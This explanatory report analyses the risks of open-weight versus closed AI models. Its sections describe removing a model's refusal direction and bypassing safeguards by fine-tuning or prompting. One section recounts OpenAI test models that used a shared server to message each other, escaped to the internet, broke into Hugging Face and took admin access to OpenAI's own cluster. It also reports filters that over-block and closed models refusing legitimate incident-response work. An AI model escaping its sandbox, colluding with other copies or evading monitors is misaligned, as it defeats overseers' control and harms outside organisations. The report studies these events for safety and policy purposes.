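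Researchers had found that fine-tuning a model to give one kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated this finding in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned an open-weight Qwen model with 14 billion weights on bad medical advice and recorded the numbers inside it as it gave harmful and harmless answers. They averaged each set and subtracted one average from the other, which gave them a pattern that distinguished the bad behaviour. Removing this pattern eliminated much of the bad behaviour, even in versions they had fine-tuned on different bad advice.

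They could not have done this through an ordinary interface, which would have shown them only the model's answers. But other researchers had first noticed the fault in GPT-4o, a closed model, using a fine-tuning service that OpenAI sells. OpenAI staff later looked for its causes inside GPT-4o, but outsiders needed an open-weight model to do that kind of work.

The same technique can also remove protections. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues used a very similar subtraction to find the pattern behind refusals in thirteen open-weight models. When they removed that pattern, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. Inspection therefore speeds up both attackers and defenders, as in Anderson's model. But an attacker can use an altered copy at once, whereas a defender's discovery protects other people only if they install the improved version or developers use the discovery to build safer models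 later.

Researchers may also not need the most dangerous weights. Qwen's 14-billion-weight model was far from the frontier even in 2025, and a laboratory could publish models of that size for research while keeping its best hacking model closed. The smaller models would be a poor substitute if some faults appear only in the most capable ones. How much safety research requires frontier weights is one of the more important unanswered questions in the dispute.

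### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A recent case raises the question of how much AI developers should disclose about what their models discover. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

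The companies had already reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also strengthening safeguards so that their models do not help people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

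*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the week before the statement. On 30 November Anthropic published a different discovery, a theoretical attack on some post-quantum encryption. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called for immediately accelerating the move to post-quantum cryptography, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and the price of Bitcoin plunged.

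Withholding the December findings is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, which concerns how to design a cipher and does not require someone who breaks one to publish the attack immediately. It is closer to the custom of giving software vendors time to prepare a patch. Anthropic published its earlier attacks on HAWK and simplified AES, which nobody could use against a working system. The December weaknesses affect cryptography already in use, which takes far longer to replace than a patch takes to install. The two companies have moved up their migration from several years away to the first half of 2027.

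Secrecy has drawbacks here too. Outside cryptographers cannot check that the threat is as distant as the companies say. Someone who records encrypted messages today might be able to read them years later, even if everyone has switched to better encryption. Other researchers, including hostile ones, can also learn from the announcement that there is something to find. The companies acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

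*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) opposes slowing legitimate research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Shafi Goldwasser does consider responsible disclosure essential when people need time to protect systems already in use, and she welcomes cooperation between laboratories, security agencies and cryptographers. She won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products.

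The companies cite her to support continuing their research, and their conduct largely fits her advice. But she also credits open inquiry and independent review for the strength of modern cryptography. AES earned its reputation because rival experts could all attack it with much the same tools. If only two companies have the models that can find the next weakness, other cryptographers will need access to those models, or to others about as good, to review ciphers as thoroughly.

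## How much danger open release adds

Criminals broke into computers long before AI could help them, and some now use closed models to do it. A criminal who uses an open-weight model might therefore have managed the same break-in without it. For this reason, researchers try to estimate a release's marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already cause with existing models and tools. This requires comparing two worlds that differ only in whether the developer publishes the weights.

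### Comparing two worlds

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues introduced the method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). It has six steps:

1. Describe the threat: who would use the open model, against whom and how.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models, for example with search engines or closed models.
3. Work out how well existing defences deal with it.
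4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm that gets past those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier studies against these steps and found that most had skipped some. Researchers might show that a model would explain how to do something dangerous, but not check whether a search engine would have explained it too. Kapoor and colleagues thought open models had added considerably to the harm from fake sexual images of real people, but judged the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low at the time.

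In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer has a model that can break into badly defended company networks and wants to know how much danger publishing it would add over the next year.

| | Weights private | Weights public, defenders change nothing | Weights public, defenders use the model too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted break-ins | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Share that succeed | 10% | 12% | 9% |
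| Successful break-ins | 200 | 360 | 270 |

Because 200 break-ins would have happened anyway, the marginal risk is 160 break-ins if defenders change nothing and 70 if they use the model. If defenders used it well enough to cut the success rate to 6%, there would be 180 break-ins, and the release would have made companies safer. If a rival were going to publish an equally capable model after five months, this developer's release would account for only five months of the added break-ins, or about 29 instead of 70.

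That last adjustment can mislead. Two developers with equally dangerous models could each argue correctly that their own release adds no danger, because the other is about to publish. The public would still suffer all 70 extra break-ins.

Small additions also accumulate. If each of ten releases adds 7% to the harm that existed before it, no single release looks alarming, but together they nearly double the harm. A developer deciding whether to release one model can reasonably compare the result with the world as it is, but a government deciding about open release in general also needs to compare today's world with one in which nobody had published such models.

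### How far open models trail in hacking

No one has directly compared the danger with open release to the danger without it. Researchers have instead measured the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. The lag indicates how long defenders have before an ability controlled by one laboratory becomes available to anyone.

In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest 18 were for people with technical training but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight were for experts with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts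 at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking when AISI tested it, did about as well as two closed models released four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other test was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has far fewer networks than tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks a hacking skill or loses track of a long plan.

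The open models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents on short tasks that both always solved.

These prices affect who could misuse the models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that the danger of misuse of the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning the models takes a lot of computing power and skill. The consultancy Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. The argument is reasonable for attackers who want to alter a model themselves. But attackers can also pay per request to use a hosted model, and Tse and colleagues themselves warn that a single altered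 copy can spread to many users.

AISI's simulated networks had no security staff and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results probably overstate every model's ability. AISI also did not try especially hard to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Its figures apply only to hacking. The newest closed models that GLM-5.2 matched dated from February 2026, before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Open models were four months behind the February models, but they would not necessarily match these April models by August.

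The next test of this was Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined it together before the weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives models 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages, with partial credit for each stage of turning a flaw into an attack. The last stage, running any code the attacker chooses, can give the attacker control of the victim's machine.

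| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws taken to the last stage, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. This difference matters less if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a one-in-ten chance of success, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. On a real network the failures might alert someone, but a small company without security staff may never notice them.

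CAISI and AISI switched off the American developers' server-side filters for these tests to measure the models' full capabilities, which members of the public normally cannot do. For an attacker who cannot get vetted access, the alternatives to Kimi K3 are older open models and filtered closed models, which may refuse to write an attack at all. An open model several months behind the frontier can therefore still give that attacker a new ability, and the marginal risk can be large well before an open model matches the best closed one.

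### Why the estimates differ

Several groups measured how far GLM-5.2 lags behind closed frontier models, and their results ranged from about three to seven months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gave separate figures for hacking and general ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* used the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it resembled | Lag |
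|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, combined hacking tests | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, combined general tests | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two government institutes agree closely on hacking. The bigger disagreement is over general ability, and much of it probably comes from the choice of test questions. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81% on a public test of repairing software. On a test of rewriting programs in another language, which CAISI wrote and kept private, the models scored 42% and 78%. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, and the questions may leak into the training data. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months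 on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones.

Easy tests also hide differences between models. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of mathematics problems for talented school pupils, and Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. CAISI reduces this problem by estimating each task's difficulty along with each model's ability, so hard tasks that only one model can solve reveal a gap that easy ones would miss. On its scale, a model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model has a 10% chance (odds of one to nine), the stronger has a 53% chance (odds of ten to nine). CAISI's estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability is less certain than its estimates for other models because it came from the 41 ExploitBench tasks alone.

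Mozilla instead compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete, which the evaluation group METR measures by how long the tasks take people. The best closed models could complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open models could. The task length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so open models were about 4.4 months behind (5.5 × log₂ 1.74). For open models, it doubled every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

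Such forecasts are fragile, because a single release can move the lag by months. DeepSeek V3 was almost ten months behind on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out in December 2024. R1 came out a month later and was only 130 days behind, by Raschka's calculation.

The lag also depends on when you measure it. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, but 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so an average over the whole year will be longer than the lag on release days. Raschka counts from the date a closed model becomes publicly available. Laboratories may have had equally good private models for months before that, and someone worried about what laboratories can do in secret would want to count from when they first had those models.

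General ability is also a poor guide to dangerous ability. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out, yet it could not complete any of the 41 browser attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this. White House adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of training the model on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so such answers would have taught Kimi K3 a lot about programming but little about attacks. If this speculation is right, the filters on closed models also slow the spread of hacking skills to open ones, but only until an open-weight developer decides to teach those skills directly.

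### GLM-5.3

Z.ai did so the next month with GLM-5.3, whose weights it held back for about two weeks. Axios reported that, according to Z.ai, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, higher than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower than both on ExploitBench.

Anthropic published its own tests in September in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could in April. *GLM-5.3*, a Spanish-language article by the web-hosting company Donweb, reports that in these tests GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference is small enough to be chance, so on this test an open-weight model had caught up with Mythos Preview in less than five months.

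Other tests show GLM-5.3 further behind the closed frontier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combines several hacking tests into one index for Epoch AI and finds that the model scores where the closed frontier did six to seven months earlier. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), though the model still trailed the leading closed ones. A model can nearly match Mythos Preview at turning a flaw into an attack and still be worse at everything else an intrusion requires.

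The main finding does not depend on Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that a cheaper open rival is dangerous, or on Z.ai, which has one in showing that its model is good. Fasano and colleagues cite CAISI's own assessment of 17 September, which also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Mozilla publishes the code of a security fix for its Firefox browser before most users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a later test in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

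GLM-5.3 is therefore the best evidence so far that open release can add a serious hacking ability. A month earlier, the best open-weight model could not reach the last stage on any of the ExploitBench flaws. Skilled people could already write browser attacks, and governments and criminals have long bought them. For everyone else, the ability shown in the Firefox result was new. The result does not measure how many people want such an attack or how many would get it past the victim's other defences.

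### Which safeguards survive

Baptista and Chen reported that, according to Z.ai, GLM-5.3 had systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and was trained to reject malicious tasks. Only the training carries over to a downloaded copy. A hosting company can add its own filters, but someone running the model privately has no reason to.

| Safeguard | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
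| Filters, monitoring and account bans | Work only where a host chooses to run them |
| Trained refusals | Remain in the download, but users can remove them |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Remains, and can be hard to reverse in some subjects |

Trained refusals vary a lot even before anyone tampers with them. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 hacking requests CAISI sent it that stated a malicious purpose. But it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve similar work without the stated purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on.

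That comparison is fair for people choosing between two online services. It is less informative about a downloaded model, whose owner does not need prompts to get around its safeguards. CAISI treats its results as a minimum because they show only how much misuse is possible by prompting. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already shared thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. With enough further training, they write, anyone can undo the safeguards of any model. Developers can only hope to increase the resources this takes.

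The most promising way to do so is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, tested this with models of 6.9 billion weights. The researchers removed text related to biological weapons from the training data, then tried to teach it to the finished models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of such training on 300 million fragments of text, more than ten times what earlier protective methods had withstood. On unrelated subjects, the filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

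A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, for example through a search tool. The models were also tiny by current standards, and larger ones may learn more from whatever gets past the filter, or piece together an answer from harmless facts. Casper and colleagues note that an attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared ineffective, so how a developer filters seems to matter. In the studies they review, filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field, but it does not give a model a lasting tendency to refuse harmful requests.

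Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure the worst case by training the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the resulting model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its high-risk threshold in both subjects. Compared with existing open-weight models, it was at most slightly more capable in biology. OpenAI gave these results as one of its reasons for releasing gpt-oss.

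This test is close to the comparison that Kapoor and colleagues asked for, because it starts from what other open models could already do and assumes that someone will remove the safeguards. The developer tested its own product, which is a weakness, although few outsiders would have had the data and computing power to test it as thoroughly. The result applies only to gpt-oss. A developer about to publish a model with the abilities of GLM-5.3 would have to repeat the experiment and might get a different result.

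Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how hard it is to filter out hacking ability. Constantin reported that removing cyberattack material from the training data cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model Moonshot released therefore kept about five-sixths of the improvement over its predecessor, which had scored 33%.

A likely reason is that hacking overlaps heavily with programming. A model that can reason about memory and find errors in code has many of the skills needed to attack a program. Casper and colleagues list offensive and defensive security as a case where nobody yet knows whether filtering can separate harmful abilities from useful ones. Dangerous virology may be easier to isolate, since most customers never need it.

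### Biology

Supporters of restriction usually worry most about biological weapons, but there is much less evidence about that risk than about hacking. Researchers can let a model attack a copy of Firefox and see whether the attack works. Because it would be unethical to test whether a model helps people make a dangerous virus, they use exams, planning exercises and harmless laboratory work instead.

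Models do very well on biology tests. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) covers practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment has failed. Expert virologists answered about 22% of the questions in their own specialities correctly, while OpenAI's o3 answered about 44% of the whole test correctly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners worked on biology problems at a computer, with or without AI. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. They also beat experts, who had only the internet, on three of the four tests that had expert results.

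The benefit was much less clear in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 beginners to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks they attempted harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five in the other group (6.6%).

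The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have made beginners about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely.

The two studies of beginners are compatible. Someone can get the right answer from a model and still contaminate a cell culture, because much laboratory skill comes from practice. But the trial tested models from mid-2025. The best open-weight models of late 2026 are more capable in general, and a newer model might be able to identify a beginner's mistake from a photograph. Because such a trial takes eight weeks to run and months to analyse, its results will always lag behind the newest models.

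There is even less evidence about open-weight models in particular. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models it tested, and in greater detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so its finding does not show that they were useful. Institutes also have good reason to withhold details of biological tests, but doing so makes their conclusions harder to check.

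For these reasons, nobody can put a credible number on the marginal risk of open release in biology. It could be close to zero if laboratory skill is the main obstacle, or large if a patient amateur with a good model can overcome it. The case for caution depends far more on how severe the harm would be than on any measurement of how likely it is.

### What people have actually done

Most of the best-documented hacking cases of 2025 and 2026 involved closed models.

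| When | What happened | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | A criminal stole data from at least 17 organisations and demanded ransoms | Claude, closed |
| September 2025 | A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state attacked about 30 organisations and got into a few | Claude, closed |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | A hacker stole data from Mexican government agencies | Claude, closed |
| July 2025 | Malware sent to Ukrainian officials asked a model which commands to run on their computers | Qwen, open-weight |
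| 2025 | Criminals sold access to chatbots called WormGPT | One used Grok, closed, and one used Mixtral, open-weight |

OpenAI's models also tried to hack into Hugging Face in July 2026, but they acted on their own. This was a failure of control at a closed laboratory, not misuse by a customer.

The most widespread documented misuse of open models involves images. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Closed services can block such requests and report the people who make them, but neither safeguard applies to someone running an altered generator on a home computer. This supports what Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 about fake sexual images. Marginal risk is also easiest to see here, because making the image is itself the harm and requires no further skill from the user.

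The hacking cases show that closed models do not prevent serious misuse. They also suggest that some attackers would rather use the best model and risk losing their account than use a weaker one that nobody can take away. If so, misuse may move to open models as they improve.

But the table cannot show which type of model criminals use more. Anthropic discovered the first two cases because it could read the attackers' conversations with Claude. Nobody has such records for a model running on a criminal's own machine. Investigators connected the Ukrainian malware with Qwen because the malware sent its prompts to a copy of the model hosted by Hugging Face. If the attackers had run the model themselves, the malware might have looked like any other.

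Even a modest difference in detection rates could reverse which type of model appears to be used in more attacks. If investigators learned about half of the serious attacks made with closed models but only one in twenty of those made with open ones, four known closed cases and two known open ones would suggest eight attacks with closed models and forty with open ones. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

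The same problem affects the evidence on GLM-5.3. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights. According to Donweb's article, Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does count against predictions of immediate disaster, since a wave of successful attacks would have been hard to miss even if nobody could tell which model the attackers had used. But it is weak evidence about quieter crimes such as espionage, which victims often discover months later. Anthropic caught the suspected Chinese group in September 2025 but didn't publish the case until November, even though it had the attackers' conversations to work from.

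## How well a few laboratories have held dangerous capabilities

Keeping a dangerous model closed protects people only if the company that holds it keeps it available to those who rely on it, stops it from doing damage during tests, and prevents others from copying it. In June 2026 a government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, and in July OpenAI models being tested broke into another company's systems. There is much less public evidence about how well laboratories prevent copying.

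### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few Project Glasswing partners. Three days later, the company received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models.

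The letter did not explain the government's concern in any detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

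Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted its product back.

The government lifted the export controls in stages. On 26 June it cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June it told Anthropic that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed export licences, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again the next day.

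By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon method more than 99% of the time. It had also promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models, prompt warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for the government's own tests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes these commitments as the condition for lifting the controls. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is. Until then, companies and governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass.

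### A secret order and its critics

The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. This law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for any activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips to particular Chinese buyers, but never to bar all foreigners from a product that had been on public sale. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

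Anthropic thinks governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Just Security similarly complains that a private order to one company leaves its competitors and the public guessing what the threat is.

Others suspected that a grudge against Anthropic lay behind the June order. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, explains that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use the models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery".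 The security researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic for describing its own product as a weapon.

The reason made little difference to customers. Fable 5 was unavailable for nineteen days, or about 5% of a year. Many cloud services promise to be available 99.9% of the time, which allows for about nine hours of failure a year. Anthropic's older models kept working, so most customers had to use a weaker model but didn't lose service altogether. But Greenberg Traurig warned companies that they first had to find every internal tool that sent requests to Fable 5, including any that did so automatically. They also had to consider which employees were foreign nationals, in case the model returned for Americans only.

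Fable 5 was also somewhat less useful after its return. The new filter blocked more harmless programming requests, as Anthropic admitted, and sent them to Opus 4.8 instead. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users also complained of refusals on basic biology questions. It predicts that other countries will respond by building their own frontier models or turning to less restrictive suppliers.

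One letter to one company took a capability away from the whole world, which is the kind of single point of failure that critics of concentration had warned about. Supporters of closed models can reply that a recall should work this way, since hundreds of millions of people lost access to the model on the same day that officials became worried about it.

If Anthropic's tests were right, though, the recall did very little about the problem that prompted it, because anyone could still use Kimi K2.7 or GPT-5.5 to find the same flaws. A recall can only remove abilities that no other available model has. Fable 5 had such abilities behind its filters, but Anthropic found that the Amazon method had not unlocked them. The order also took Mythos 5 away from partners who were using it to defend their own software, and those outside the United States waited longest to get it back.

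### How OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face

A month later, a closed laboratory lost control of models it had not released. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this happened while the company was testing several models' hacking ability. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible. It was comparable in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part.

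OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it applies for customers. The models were supposed to work alone, without internet access. But they could reach a shared internal server that supplied software packages, and they found ways to use it to leave messages for one another and to get online.

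OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. During the incident, copies of the models exchanged messages about their tasks, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among these 198. Some of the copies began to search for the answers online and concluded that Hugging Face, the model repository, might be storing them. Most already had the hidden text by then, but they had read that the test also checked how a model obtained it, so they continued the attack to satisfy this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

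| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, a model leaves a note on the shared server asking other copies for a file |
| Late May | Models reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the hacking test, but they let it continue |
| 4–7 July | The models' activity crashes the server. OpenAI blocks the known routes and resumes testing |
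| 8 July | Models get back online by another route |
| 11–13 July | They break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the activity, and it realises that its own models were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

According to OpenAI's technical report, the models ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained passwords and other credentials for several of the company's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets. Hugging Face still had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, and it advised users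 to replace their own access keys.

OpenAI (2026) found that the models had also used credentials exposed on the internet to enter four accounts at four other services. On 19 July they gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. By October, after a wider review, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

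OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. A team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. The staff who investigated the alert on 27 June connected the messages to the test, but advised that there was no need to stop it. The leaders who dealt with the server's crash in July did not understand the significance of the messages or the internet access.

OpenAI also had software that checks a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running the software on these tests. When the company later tried an improved version on the records, it found that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This result slightly overstates how well the software would have worked, because OpenAI improved it already knowing what had happened.

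Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 16 July whether the break-in had affected OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to help cancel some credentials that its own investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

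Other laboratories have had such problems too. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of US Rep. Ted Lieu's office, also mentions disclosures involving Anthropic and Meta. A Meta model in development hacked an outside system after an independent testing company set up the test incorrectly. Meta publishes some of its models and keeps others closed, but every developer has to test a new model privately before deciding what to do with it.

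### Why the responders used an open model

Hugging Face wanted AI to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. It first tried closed models, which Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because it involved submitting the attacker's commands and malicious code.

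Fable 5's filters were bound to cause some trouble like this, because Anthropic had deliberately made them block many probably harmless requests to let fewer dangerous ones through. It had widened this safety margin for Fable 5's launch, and the filter it added to get the export order lifted blocked still more. Hugging Face needed the model about two weeks after that filter took effect. Fable 5 might have refused even without the new filter, since Opus refused too.

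Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. With the model's help, the company did in hours work that it would normally expect to take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials in it, on the company's own systems.

A closed laboratory's models caused the damage, another closed laboratory's safeguards hindered the investigation, and an open model helped to complete it. This gives supporters of open weights a strong example, although what it implies for other defenders is a separate question. Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models, said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on closed ones. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders.

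### The second escape

After the incident, OpenAI separated its test environments more thoroughly from the internet and from one another. It paused some training and began to require monitoring of models' reasoning whenever it gave tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff were to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI published these measures on 26 August.

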